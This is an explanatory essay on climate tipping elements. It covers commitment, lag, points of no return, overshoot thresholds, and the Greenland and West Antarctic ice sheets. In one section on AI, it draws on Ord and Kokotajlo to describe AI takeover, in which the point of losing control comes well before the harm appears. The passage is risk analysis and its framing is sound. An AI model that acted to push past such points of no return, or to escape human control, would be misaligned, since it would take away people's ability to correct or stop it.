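# Commitment and realization in climate tipping elements and AI points of no return

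## Committed change and realized change

In climate science, a tipping element is a part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, an ocean current or a large forest, that can shift into a different state once warming passes a certain level. Feedbacks sustain the shift. Melting sea ice, for example, exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Some shifts take a few years, but others take far longer than the warming that triggered them. A few decades of high temperatures may be enough to start the loss of an ice sheet, which may then take thousands of years to complete.

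That delay is useful because people can move away from a coast in a thousand years, and if they cool the planet soon enough, they may keep some of the ice. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence also speak of points of no return, meaning moments after which nobody could regain control of an AI system or recall something already released. It is much less clear that AI would leave a similar delay. The loss of control and the harm might come years apart or almost together, and a plan that makes sense in one case may be useless in the other. Climate scientists have had to describe the timing of events carefully, so their terms are a good place to start.

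### Thresholds, commitment and lag

*Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) traces the phrase "tipping point" to nineteenth-century industry, where it meant the point at which a rail wagon of coal at a Yorkshire foundry tipped over and emptied. From the 1950s onward, social scientists used it to describe how white residents left American neighbourhoods once the share of non-white residents passed some level. Malcolm Gladwell's book *The Tipping Point* (2000) then made the phrase widely known. Gladwell's tipping points, such as a sudden fashion for Hush Puppies shoes, spread by contagion, turn a small cause into a large effect, and happen fast.

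Timothy Lenton and colleagues defined tipping points for climate science in 2008. They kept the small cause and large effect from Gladwell's definition, required only feedbacks instead of contagion, and dropped the requirement of speed. A climate tipping point may therefore play out over millennia, which is probably not what most people expect from the phrase. Kopp and colleagues wrote partly to clear up that confusion.

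In their terms, a tipping element is any system with a critical threshold, past which a small increase in pressure can lead, through feedbacks, to a large change of state. Social and engineered systems can qualify as well as natural ones. Many tipping elements also show hysteresis, which means that restoring the old state may require reducing the pressure to well below the threshold.

A change is committed when it will happen if present pressures persist, even if little of it has happened yet. It is realized when it takes place, and the lag is the time between commitment and realization. Similarly, the equilibrium of a chemical mixture can shift at once while the mixture reacts slowly toward it.

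Sea level is the clearest numerical example. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the planet warms by about 2.8 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, and the median projection for sea level rise by then is about 0.6 metres. If warming stayed at 2.8 °C, the rise would eventually reach about 6.4 metres, because ice sheets and the deep ocean take centuries or millennia to adjust to warmer air. Roughly a tenth of the committed rise would therefore have happened by 2100. The exact ratio means little, because Kopp and colleagues took the two figures from separate studies and both are quite uncertain.

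Realized change can lag behind committed change even where there is no threshold. Frozen Arctic soils hold at least 1,300 to 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, and seventeen experts estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of it could decompose this century. If they are right, the thaw releases too little carbon to reach a threshold beyond which it would sustain itself. Warming still commits the soil to emissions that arrive long afterwards.

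Kopp and colleagues sort tipping elements by whether the lag between commitment and realization is significant. They call an element "Gladwellian" if there is almost no lag, and they would reserve the term "tipping point" for the thresholds of those elements. The likely candidates respond within about a decade and include the Atlantic overturning circulation (the system of currents that carries heat northward), Arctic sea ice, the West African monsoon and coral reefs. The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, permafrost carbon, and the Amazon and boreal forests respond more slowly.

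A forest can be committed to collapse while it still looks healthy. In one climate model, the Amazon became committed to losing most of its trees between 1 °C and 3 °C of warming, but it had lost hardly any when the simulation reached 3 °C. Later work found that the model's tropical forests were too sensitive to heat, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

The same list has four social entries: conflict, migration, environmental policy and the spread of technology. All four are on the fast side. The list is short and has only one reference per entry, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that human systems have a long built-in lag.

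Later authors have mostly gone on saying "tipping point" for fast and slow elements alike, which makes "critical threshold" the safer general term.

### What the lag is good for

Kopp and colleagues give three reasons to care about the lag. One is that it may delay the harm so long that it hardly counts as harm. Evidence from the last warm period between ice ages suggests that 2 °C of warming commits the sea to rising 6 to 9 metres. If the rise takes millennia, they argue, people and ecosystems might adapt with very little harm.

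The timescale of millennia matters because the same rise over three centuries would average 2 or 3 metres per century, several times the pace projected for this century. The importance of the rise also depends on how far ahead people look. A review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, notes that two of the most influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or even 10,000. A slow rise matters little within the political horizon but fully within the ethical one, as does the question of whether the people who caused it may leave others to adapt.

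The lag also affects whether there is any warning. As some systems approach a threshold, they recover more slowly from small disturbances and their fluctuations grow. With little or no lag, these signs have no time to show. A very long lag can be just as bad, because it usually means a sluggish system, whose signs may develop too slowly to detect. Useful warnings need a shift that is slow compared with the system's own fluctuations, and fluctuations quick enough to measure. An ice sheet could well pass its threshold without visible warning.

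People may avert some or all of a committed change if they bring the temperature back below the threshold before the change has fully happened. Kopp and colleagues think that a rapid return from 2.8 °C of warming to zero might avoid much of the committed sea-level rise, though hysteresis means this isn't guaranteed. People can also act on something other than the original cause. A cart rolling down a steep hill is committed to reaching the bottom, but if friction slows it enough, someone may have time to steer it onto a gentler slope. For the ice sheets, such proposals include reflecting sunlight away from Earth and pumping water into the interior of Antarctica, which would take an enormous amount of energy.

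Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Some suggest that reflecting sunlight could shrink or slow the committed loss of an ice sheet. Others reply that much of the change may be locked in by the time anyone recognizes the commitment. The dispute is largely about detection. People can't use the early part of a lag if they don't know it has begun, so the room to act, the part of the lag in which they can still reverse, soften or adapt to the change, may be much shorter than the lag.

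### Commitment and the point of no return

"Committed" has two easily confused meanings in this literature, and Kopp and colleagues use the word for both. In the weaker sense, a change will follow if a condition holds, as 6.4 metres of sea-level rise will if the warming stays at 2.8 °C. In the stronger sense, the change can no longer be prevented. Once the coal wagon has leaned far enough, the foundry workers cannot stop it from going over.

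It is clearer to use "commitment" only in the conditional sense, and "point of no return" for the last moment when some available action can still prevent the outcome. Commitment depends on the system and the pressures now acting on it. The point of no return also depends on what people are able to do, and it may come well after commitment.

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) put the relevant moments on a single timeline in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a paper on early warnings. The system crosses its threshold a lead time δ after the warning. Meanwhile, people need a time τ_dec to decide what to do and a further time τ_act before the action starts to take effect. After the crossing, there is sometimes a window of length τ_rev in which it is still possible to "reverse commitment to tipping", which implies that commitment does not mean inevitability. Climate scientists call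 such a temporary crossing an overshoot.

A strong enough response therefore has δ + τ_rev after the warning to take effect, not just δ. In a hypothetical case, the warning comes 20 years before the crossing and the response takes 30 years, so it arrives ten years after the crossing. If the system can tolerate 40 years past the threshold, the deadline is 60 years after the warning, and the response arrives with 30 years to spare. If the system tolerates no overshoot, commitment and the point of no return coincide, and the response comes too late.

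Reversing an environmental trend does not always help, even when the reversal comes early. In *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019) study a mathematical model of plants and the herbivores that graze on them. The herbivores thrive if their food supply improves slowly but die out if it improves too fast, because the plants outgrow the grazing. Rabbits, for example, avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators. The system tips because of the rate of change, without crossing a critical level. When O'Keeffe and Wieczorek reverse the trend partway, the herbivores survive in some cases. In others they die out despite the reversal, and these cases are the points of no return. In still others, the reversal itself causes a collapse that would not otherwise have happened.

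Their definition allows only one kind of action, reversing the trend. A gamekeeper who could also bring in more animals might have a later point of no return in the same ecosystem. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) formally defines a measure that accounts for this difference. The measure is the longest time that can pass without intervention before the system reaches a critical state that is "unmanageable", and what counts as manageable depends on what the decision maker can do.

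### Dates for climate policy and for AI

In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) define the point of no return as the first year in which it is too late to start cutting emissions in earnest and still have a chosen chance of staying below a chosen temperature in 2100. To estimate this year, they built a simple model with random variation that reproduces the spread of results from large climate models, and ran it under policies of different speeds.

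For a 67 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C, the point of no return is 2035, provided that the share of renewables in the energy supply then rises by two percentage points every year. It moves to 2045 if the share can rise by five points a year, and would be 2051 if the world could stop all emissions overnight.

The three cases assume the same atmospheric physics, so the sixteen-year gap between the earliest and latest dates comes entirely from how fast people can act once they start. The date also depends on how much risk people accept. At the slower pace, anyone who insisted on a 95 per cent chance of meeting the target faced a point of no return in 2022. None of these years marks a physical threshold, since 2 °C is a limit that governments chose. Missing the date means missing the target, which is bad, but plenty would still be worth doing at 2.1 °C. Nothing would signal the date when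 it came. Aengenheyster and colleagues expect people to establish that the world has crossed a temperature threshold only in hindsight, from long averages.

The idea reached AI partly through a remark about climate change. In March 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord was promoting *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, which could destroy humanity's long-term potential. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord explained an estimate of one in six for the chance of such a catastrophe this century. The estimate includes cases in which humanity still exists in 2100 but can no longer be saved. Ord gave the example of climate change, "where the effects are very delayed", and said that "the time of action and the time when you can do something about it" matters more than the date of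 the event itself.

Ord's next example is an asteroid impact. The critical moment is the last one at which people could have launched a mission to deflect the asteroid or started to stockpile enough food. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens then, because that is when humanity loses its potential, though any deaths may come later. There may still be time to stockpile food after it is too late to deflect the asteroid, so the point of no return for the impact can differ from the one for survival. Anyone who announces a point of no return should therefore specify which outcome has become unavoidable.

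Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, quotes Ord's remark in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) and applies it to AI. Kokotajlo argues that people who plan their careers around the date when AI might take over the world should focus instead on the date when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That could happen years before any AI holds political power, even while the dangerous system is still confined to a laboratory. Kokotajlo adds that this influence may decline over several years, and may already have begun to, in which case there is no single date to identify.

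The definition is relative to a particular group. People who work on AI risk could lose their influence while a government could still choose to step in. That would be a point of no return for them but not yet for everybody, much as a slow energy transition runs out of time before a fast one does.

A larger difference from the ice sheets concerns what people can do during the lag. A slow tipping element offers hope because people can still prevent the outcome between commitment and the point of no return. Ord and Kokotajlo worry about the period between the point of no return and the harm, when life may look much as it did before but people can only prepare. A long lag could consist mostly of either period, so its length alone doesn't show how much time people have to prevent the outcome. Kokotajlo's argument makes it plausible that AI takeover could have a lag, but it gives no reason to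 think that people could use that lag to prevent anything.

### Reaction time against time left

Whether a given stretch of time is long enough depends on how quickly people move. Timothy Lenton and six colleagues offered a way to express this in *Climate tipping points – too risky to bet against*, a 2019 article in the journal *Nature*. As Down To Earth's *Scientists confirm that we are indeed in a climate emergency* reports, they define an emergency as the product of risk and urgency, and urgency as a ratio:

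U = τ / T

Here τ is the reaction time, which covers noticing the danger, deciding on a response and carrying it out, and T is the intervention time left to avoid a bad outcome. If U is below 1, the response can be finished in time. Above 1, people have lost control of the outcome even if they start at once and make no mistakes. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, one of the seven, used the *Titanic* as an illustration and called it "a control problem", according to Air Mail's *When is an emergency really an emergency?* (2019). In this example, T is the time from sighting the iceberg to hitting it, and τ is the time the crew needs to react and the ship needs to turn, with the ship's turning taking up most of it.

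Suppose a response takes 30 years and there are 100 years left. Then U = 30/100 = 0.3, and the response can start up to 70 years from now and still finish in time. Now suppose a response takes 12 months and there are 3 months left. Then U = 12/3 = 4, and the response finishes nine months late even if it starts immediately, although it is thirty times faster than the first.

The 30 years is Lenton and colleagues' best case for how long the world needs to bring net emissions to zero, but the 100 years is not their figure. They thought that the time left to prevent tipping "could already have shrunk towards zero", which would make the ratio grow without limit, and they concluded that the world might already have lost control. The same τ can therefore give 0.3 or a very large ratio, depending on T, which is much harder to know than τ. Their wording puts the end of T at tipping, but where a system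 tolerates some overshoot, the true deadline is later and the ratio is lower.

A ratio above 1 also does not justify inaction, because it rules out only one particular response, and there may be a quicker, cruder one. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that even mitigation that fails to prevent tipping can delay it, and a delay lengthens T for whatever people try next. In the 12-month case, though, the delay would have to be at least nine months. Without it, people would have to shorten the response to under three months or start it nine months before anyone saw the need.

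## The Greenland ice sheet

If all of Greenland's ice melted, the sea would rise by about seven metres. The world may already be close to the ice sheet's critical threshold, or past it. Model experiments suggest that crossing the threshold does not make the loss of the ice sheet inevitable, because the ice responds slowly. The temperature could exceed the threshold for a century or more and then come back down, leaving most of the ice in place. The sea would still rise in the meantime, by half a metre to several metres.

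### How the melting feeds itself

The top of a thick ice sheet sits high up, where the air is colder. In the melt-elevation feedback, the surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, which makes it melt faster. Modellers commonly assume that air warms by 6 °C for every kilometre of descent, so a surface that has sunk by 100 metres is 0.6 °C warmer. A surface sinking by 10 centimetres a year would take a thousand years to warm that much.

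The feedback therefore starts at zero and grows as the surface sinks. Krinner (2025) explains in *Permafrost and ice sheets* that modest warming could melt the ice for thousands of years before the feedback made much difference. If the air cools during that period, the ice can regain its height. Eventually the surface sinks so far that melting continues even after the air has cooled, and only then is the loss irreversible. The irreversibility is passive, in that nothing prevents the ice from rebuilding except that the surface is too low and too warm.

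Other processes speed up or slow the loss of ice. As with sea ice, a darker surface speeds up melting. Warmer air also brings more snow, which thickens the ice. As the ice sheet loses weight, the bedrock beneath it rises by millimetres a year and lifts the ice back toward colder air, but this uplift matters only over millennia.

### Where the threshold lies

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) puts Greenland's threshold at about 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 0.8 to 3 °C. Its best estimate is that the ice sheet would take 10,000 years to collapse, with a range of 1,000 to 15,000. The further the temperature exceeds the threshold, the faster the collapse.

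The world had warmed by about 1.1 °C when Armstrong McKay and colleagues wrote. Under their estimated range for the threshold, Greenland might already have been committed to melting, or the threshold might still have been almost two degrees away. Not everyone accepts that there is a threshold for total collapse. One model that couples the ice to the atmosphere showed none, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found only limited evidence that the ice would be lost irreversibly below 3 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues reply that even in that model some of the loss became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5 °C. They also point to geological evidence that the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period.

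Even if the threshold were known exactly, the date of collapse might not be predictable. Kypke, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Chaotic fluctuations in Greenland ice streams limit predictability of ice sheet collapse*, ran 105 simulations of the ice sheet near its threshold, which in their model lies 1.28 °C above present-day temperatures. Two fast-flowing ice streams in the north kept surging and stalling at irregular intervals, which affected when the collapse began. Three runs had identical warming, to slightly below the threshold, and differed only in their starting state. If the threshold were sharp, the ice should not have collapsed in any of them, but it did, after roughly 250,000, 300,000 and 350,000 years. Delays that long don't matter in practice to anyone alive, but they mean that nobody could watch the ice and say with confidence that its collapse had become inevitable.

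### Testing the overshoot

In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) used two independent ice-sheet models to test what happens if the world passes the threshold and then cools. The Parallel Ice Sheet Model (PISM) takes the regional climate as given and adjusts it for the height of the ice. Yelmo-REMBO couples the ice to a simple regional atmosphere, so snowfall changes as the edge of the ice retreats.

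In the baseline runs, the temperature rose until 2100 and then stayed constant for 100,000 years. Nearly all the ice disappeared if global warming exceeded 1.7 °C in Yelmo-REMBO or 2.3 °C in PISM. PISM also had intermediate stable states, in which the south-west of the island was bare and between half and nine-tenths of the ice remained. In the hottest runs, with more than 6 °C of global warming, the ice was gone within 5,000 years in both models.

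In the next simulations, the temperature rose until 2100 and fell over the following century. If warming was down to 1.5 °C or lower by 2200, the ice sheet survived in both models, even after a peak above 6 °C, and Greenland's long-term contribution to sea level stayed below one metre. The height of the peak had little effect because the ice had so little time to react to it. If the final temperature was above the model's threshold, the ice eventually melted, however low the peak had been.

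Slower cooling made sea level peak much higher. In runs that ended at 0.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, roughly the level of the late twentieth century, Greenland's contribution to sea level peaked at around half a metre when the cooling took less than 500 years. When it took 1,000 years, the peak stayed below 1.25 metres. With the highest temperatures and 5,000 years of cooling, all the ice in Yelmo-REMBO melted, raising sea level by seven metres, and then grew back. The same happened in PISM when the cooling took 10,000 years.

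The ice sheet can "survive" an overshoot in the sense that it disappears for thousands of years, during which sea level is higher, and later returns. But in Yelmo-REMBO, within about half a degree below the threshold, an intact ice sheet would persist while one that had melted would not fully grow back. Because of this hysteresis, a slow return to just below the threshold may not be enough to restore the ice.

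The two models produce the same general pattern, which is somewhat reassuring, but both are coarse, with grid cells 16 to 20 kilometres wide, and neither includes a full model of the atmosphere. Bochow and colleagues also note that the Arctic may warm faster relative to the rest of the world than they assumed, which would leave less room for an overshoot.

*Timescale competition controls tipping behaviour under climate overshoot*, a preprint based on a more complete model of the Earth system, reaches the less hopeful conclusion that a temporary overshoot can irreversibly commit the ice sheet to long-term loss. In its simulations, Greenland kept losing ice even under strong mitigation, while sea ice and ocean currents recovered. The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, because the preprint covers extended overshoots over several millennia, whereas Bochow and colleagues followed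 the ice for 100,000 years. For the first few thousand years, an ice sheet that will eventually grow back could look much like one that won't.

### A rule for safe overshoots

A very simple model shows why a system can pass its threshold and still return. Let x describe the state of the system, such as how far an ice sheet has shrunk, and let r be the pressure on it, measured from the threshold. Below the threshold r is negative, and above it r is positive. The state changes according to

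τx′ = x² + r

where x′ is the rate of change of x, and τ is the system's own timescale. (It is not the reaction time that the same letter stands for in the urgency ratio.)

When r is negative, the system has two equilibria. The one at x = −√(−r) is stable, so the system returns to it after a small push. The one at x = +√(−r) is unstable. If x is below it, the system moves back to the stable state, but if x is above it, the x² term grows and x keeps rising. As r rises toward zero, the two equilibria move together, and at zero they merge and vanish. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. When r is above zero, the system has no equilibrium, so x keeps rising from any starting point.

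At first, though, it rises slowly. Near x = 0 the x² term is tiny and the speed is only about r/τ. If r stays constant, the time for the whole passage from the old state to the runaway is

∫ τ dx / (x² + r) = πτ/√r

with x running from minus infinity to plus infinity.

Now suppose that the pressure goes above the threshold for a total time t, following a parabola with its peak at r. If s is the time since the peak, the pressure at any moment is r(1 − 4s²/t²). To find the borderline between returning and running away, try a path on which x rises at a steady rate, x = as. Putting this into the equation gives

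τa = a²s² + r − 4rs²/t²

The two sides can match at every moment only if the s² terms cancel, which requires a = 2√r/t, and if τa = r. Together these give r·t² = 4τ². On this path the system leaves the stable state and ends up balanced exactly on the ridge. If the excursion is a little lower or shorter, the system stays on the near side of the ridge and slides back. An overshoot is therefore safe if

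r·t² < 4τ²

*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) gives the general condition for any system with a fold, a₀²κRt² ≤ 4. Here R is the peak, a₀ measures how strongly the pressure acts on the system near the threshold, and κ describes how sharply the fold curves. In the simple model, a₀ is 1/τ and κ is 1, which gives the same rule.

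Another test used a model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. When the reflected fraction peaked 0.005 above its threshold, it could stay above the threshold for about 30 years without shutting down the monsoon. When it peaked 0.02 above, the limit was about 15 years. Making the overshoot four times as high therefore halved the time available, as the rule predicts.

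The rule is approximate for real systems. It works best when the overshoot is small, slow and roughly parabolic. Random disturbances make it less accurate, because an unlucky run of them can tip a system that has never crossed its threshold.

If r peaks at 0.04, its square root is 0.2, so the longest safe excursion is 2τ/0.2 = 10τ, and the passage at constant pressure takes πτ/0.2, or about 15.7τ.

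| System's timescale τ | Longest safe excursion | Passage if r stays at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1,000 years | about 1,570 years |
| One week | 10 weeks | about 16 weeks |

Both timescales are invented, and the proportions are the same in each row. In the first case, people could argue for 50 years, take another 200 to bring the pressure down, and still have centuries left. In the second, they would have to notice the problem, agree on a response and complete it within ten weeks, which is faster than most governments can pass a law. Both systems tolerate an overshoot, but only the first gives human institutions enough time to reverse it.

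### How much time the climate allows

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the rule to simple models of four tipping elements. They concluded that the point of no return for a slow element lies beyond its threshold, by an amount that depends on the element's timescale, how fast people can reduce the warming, and the temperature at which the climate finally stabilizes.

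One of the four elements, an ice cap with a threshold of 2 °C, survived a peak of 3 °C as long as the temperature settled at 1.5 °C within 400 years. A model of the Amazon forest had a higher threshold but responded much faster. When warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5 °C, the ice cap disappeared and the forest survived. When it peaked at 5 °C but settled within 120 years, the ice cap survived and the forest died back. Fast elements therefore limit the safe peak temperature, and slow ones limit the safe long-term temperature.

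Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *ESD Ideas*, extended this to a much longer list of elements, using the thresholds and timescales from Armstrong McKay and colleagues. If warming settled at 2 °C, between four and seven elements would probably tip. If it peaked at 2 °C but stayed above 1.5 °C for only 100 years, the number would fall to between two and four. Possibly none would tip if warming peaked below 2.5 °C and stayed above 1.5 °C for less than 30 years. Greenland would tip only after more than 10,000 years above 1.5 °C.

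That last figure should be treated with care because it uses the central estimate of Greenland's timescale, τ, and the safe duration in the rule is proportional to τ. If the true timescale were 1,000 years, at the low end of the range, the limit would fall to about 1,000 years. The limit also applies only to tipping, so staying within it does not rule out damage. In the experiments by Bochow and colleagues, overshoots of several thousand years could melt the entire ice sheet before it grew back.

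The 2025 analysis also assumes that every threshold is a fold, that temperatures rise and fall symmetrically, and that the elements do not affect one another (though some of the threshold estimates probably include a few such effects). The last assumption is doubtful for Greenland because its meltwater flows into the North Atlantic and can weaken the overturning circulation. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the overshoot rule for linked systems of this kind.

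In a simple model, the danger to the Atlantic overturning circulation depends on how fast Greenland melts. If the ice sheet takes more than about 2,355 years to collapse, the meltwater never pushes the circulation past its threshold. If it takes between about 1,810 and 2,355 years, the circulation passes the threshold but recovers, and if it collapses faster than that, the circulation tips. The study's best estimates place the real ice sheet in the slowest case, so the link may not matter much, but a hotter world would melt the ice faster and move it toward the other two cases.

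All of these results assume that people can cool the planet again. Ritchie and colleagues warned in 2021 that available technology might not allow a rapid fall in temperature, and that this limits the point of no return in practice. Their 2025 analysis leaves feasibility aside, but cites Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues' *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) for the technical, economic and sustainability limits on carbon dioxide removal. The 2025 analysis also puts warming under current commitments at about 2.7 °C by the end of the century and still rising, which is outside the 30-year, 2.5 °C case.

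Cutting emissions to zero would roughly stop the warming. To bring the temperature back below Greenland's threshold, people would probably also have to remove a great deal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and keep it out. They may have centuries to do this, because the ice sheet melts slowly. If they can't do it at all, the slow melting would only delay the harm.

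## The West Antarctic ice sheet

West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5.3 metres. Much of the ice rests on bedrock far below sea level, so the ocean can melt it from beneath, and once it starts to retreat, the shape of the bed may keep it retreating. Recent simulations suggest that the present climate, if it lasted, would eventually destroy the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers, which are losing ice faster than any other part of Antarctica. If that is right, the ice sheet is already committed to losing them, but nobody knows when that commitment began. The loss would take centuries, and how much that time helps coastal cities depends on how fast the sea rises during it.

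### How retreat can sustain itself

Where a glacier flows into the sea, its inland part rests on the bed and its outer part floats. The floating part is an ice shelf, and the boundary between the two is the grounding line. An ice shelf slows the ice behind it by dragging against the sides of its bay and high spots on the sea floor, an effect glaciologists call buttressing.

The water that reaches Thwaites and Pine Island lies below 300 to 500 metres and is about 0.5 to 1.2 °C, according to *Repeated major inland retreat of Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers (West Antarctica)*. This is 3 to 4 °C above the melting point of the ice it touches. The water thins the ice shelves from below, so they hold the glaciers back less, and the glaciers speed up and thin.

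Ice lifts off the bed when its thickness falls below about 1.12 times the depth of the water, the ratio of seawater density to ice density. The grounding line of Thwaites is now on a rise in the bed about 500 metres below sea level, so the ice there floats once it is thinner than about 560 metres. The grounding line then moves inland.

Under much of West Antarctica the bed slopes down inland, so a retreating grounding line moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. Further inland, Thwaites has a trench 1,400 metres deep, where the ice at the grounding line would have to be nearly 1,570 metres thick. As the outflow increases, the glacier loses more ice than snowfall replaces, thins, and retreats further. This process, called the marine ice-sheet instability, continues until the grounding line reaches a part of the bed that rises inland. Retreat tends to stop there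 because the water becomes shallower and the ice thinner, so less ice flows out. Krinner writes that the instability can become irreversible within a few decades and then take a few centuries to run its course.

Researchers disagree about how far the retreat sustains itself. In the standard account, which *Cascading tipping points of Antarctica and the Southern Ocean* summarizes, the retreat continues even after its original cause has gone. But the mathematical theory behind that account leaves out changes in buttressing. In the simulations in *Present-day mass loss rates are a precursor for West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* (van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2025), a large new ice shelf formed as the glaciers retreated and held back the remaining ice, so the collapse needed warm water to continue. If the real glaciers behave this way, cooling the water could still stop their retreat.

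Rising bedrock may also slow the ice loss. As the ice above it thins, the bed near these glaciers can rise by tens of millimetres a year, much faster than in Greenland, and this uplift makes the water at the grounding line shallower. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025) cites modelling in which uplift slowed the loss of West Antarctic ice by up to 40 per cent over several centuries of low emissions. With high emissions, the ice retreated faster than the bed could rise.

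A more speculative mechanism, marine ice-cliff instability, could make the collapse much faster. If an ice shelf broke up quickly, it might expose a cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff would fall into the sea and expose another behind it, and so on inland. Nobody has observed this process, but the IPCC's most extreme storyline, with more than 15 metres of sea-level rise by 2300, depends on it.

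Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, tested for this instability in three ice-sheet models by removing all the floating ice at once. In the model behind the extreme projections, cliffs failed at 80 metres above the water. Morlighem and colleagues used a newer estimate of 135 metres, and the front of Thwaites hardly moved over the next 100 simulated years. They then forced the grounding line back into deeper water by a kilometre a year for 50 years and removed the floating ice again. The front retreated a little and stopped, because the exposed glacier sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliff. Icebergs would have had to break off 25 times as fast to start a runaway retreat.

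Morlighem and colleagues acknowledge that the newer estimate may overstate the strength of the cliffs, and their result doesn't rule out the slower instability. Krinner thinks the present evidence alone would justify discarding the cliff mechanism, but that scientists who advise governments can't ignore a possibility with such large consequences.

### Whether collapse is already committed

Modellers can test for commitment by holding the climate constant and letting the ice respond. Van den Akker and colleagues did this with two ice-sheet models. They first adjusted the ocean temperature and the friction at the bed until the models reproduced the thinning that satellites observe, then ran them forward with no further warming. Many earlier simulations had started from an ice sheet in balance, although the real one is out of balance.

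Thwaites and Pine Island collapsed in every model run except a control that left out the present thinning. In the main run, Antarctica lost ice slowly for about 500 years, at first adding half a millimetre a year to sea level. The collapse began when the grounding line of Thwaites passed a ridge some 45 kilometres inland. By year 750 the two basins were almost empty and had raised sea level by about 1.2 metres. Different assumptions about the physics moved the collapse to between 300 and 2,500 years from now, but had little effect on its pace, which was about 3 millimetres of sea-level rise a year for roughly 200 years.

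These runs also suggest that the point of no return is still some way off. When van den Akker and colleagues cut the melting under the floating ice to a quarter of its present rate, the glaciers eventually grew back, as long as the cut came within the first 200 years. Halving the melting only delayed the collapse, even when the cut came after just 50 years. Stopping all melting halted the collapse at any stage, though the ice grew back more slowly than it had disappeared. As with emissions, the deadline depends on what people can do. Stopping the melting would require cooling the water under the shelves by 2 to 4 °C, and nobody has a tested way to do that.

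Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They warmed a model of the whole continent very slowly, pausing at each full degree until the ice stopped changing, and examined 18 drainage basins separately. At 1 °C of warming, less than today's 1.3 °C or so, the basin that contains Thwaites and Pine Island lost about 70 per cent of the ice that can raise sea level, equivalent to a rise of 0.9 metres. Between 1 and 2 °C, West Antarctica became committed to losing about 40 per cent of such ice, equivalent to 2.1 metres. Such runs show how much ice is eventually lost but not how long the loss takes.

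The Potsdam Institute's *Scientists say next few years vital to securing the future* (2025) describes simulations of four metres of sea-level rise over hundreds of years. In some, a further quarter of a degree of ocean warming was enough to trigger the rise, and in others no further warming was needed.

Other results leave more room for doubt. Stokes and colleagues cite simulations under the present climate in which Antarctica adds a metre or so to sea level by the year 3000, but the results range from a rise of 2.1 metres to a fall of 0.4 metres. Another analysis they cite found that the retreat is not yet irreversible but would become so if present conditions continued, raising sea level by 2.7 to 3.5 metres over millennia. In an earlier study with one of the models that van den Akker and colleagues used, the glaciers collapsed only if the ocean became 1 to 2 °C warmer than in its earlier,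 balanced state. There are too few old measurements to show whether the ocean has already warmed that much.

Present conditions are unlikely to continue, because the Amundsen Sea, into which both glaciers flow, will probably warm. In simulations with a regional ocean model, it warmed by 0.8 to 1.4 °C per century, depending on emissions, compared with 0.25 °C in the twentieth century. The trend was statistically the same whether the world held warming to 1.5 °C, held it to 2 °C or followed a mid-range emissions path. It differed only under an extreme path with very high fossil fuel use, and not until about 2045. The simulations used a single ocean model driven by a single climate model, and kept the ice shelves a fixed shape. Still, they suggest that emission cuts can do little to slow this warming for several decades. The glaciologist Ted Scambos, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, thinks any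 chance of halting the melting depends on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as well as cutting emissions.

Stokes and colleagues conclude that at least a partial collapse of the ice sheet will almost inevitably start this century, if it hasn't already. This conclusion is stronger than the ice-sheet models alone support, but it is reasonable if the projected ocean warming is right.

### When anyone could know

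The present retreat may have begun in the 1940s, after both glaciers had been fairly stable for most of the past 10,000 years or so. Stokes and colleagues cite evidence that a prolonged El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, brought warmer water to the glaciers at that time and started an episode of retreat. Systematic satellite measurements of the ice sheets began only in 1992. That record is short for an ice sheet that takes centuries to respond, and it is hard to separate natural swings in the ocean from a lasting trend.

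The tipping date is also uncertain in models. In *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise*, the basin tips in about 2095, 2185 or 2215, depending only on how the model represents water beneath the ice, a process that is poorly observed.

In *Runaway Climate*, the climate scientist James Hansen (2026) describes a stronger condition than commitment. He uses "runaway climate" to mean a climate pushed past the point of no return, at which devastating consequences for young people become impossible to avoid. The older meaning was a planet that loses its oceans, as Venus did. Hansen urges people to learn from the past in time to avoid leaving the young "a situation out of their control".

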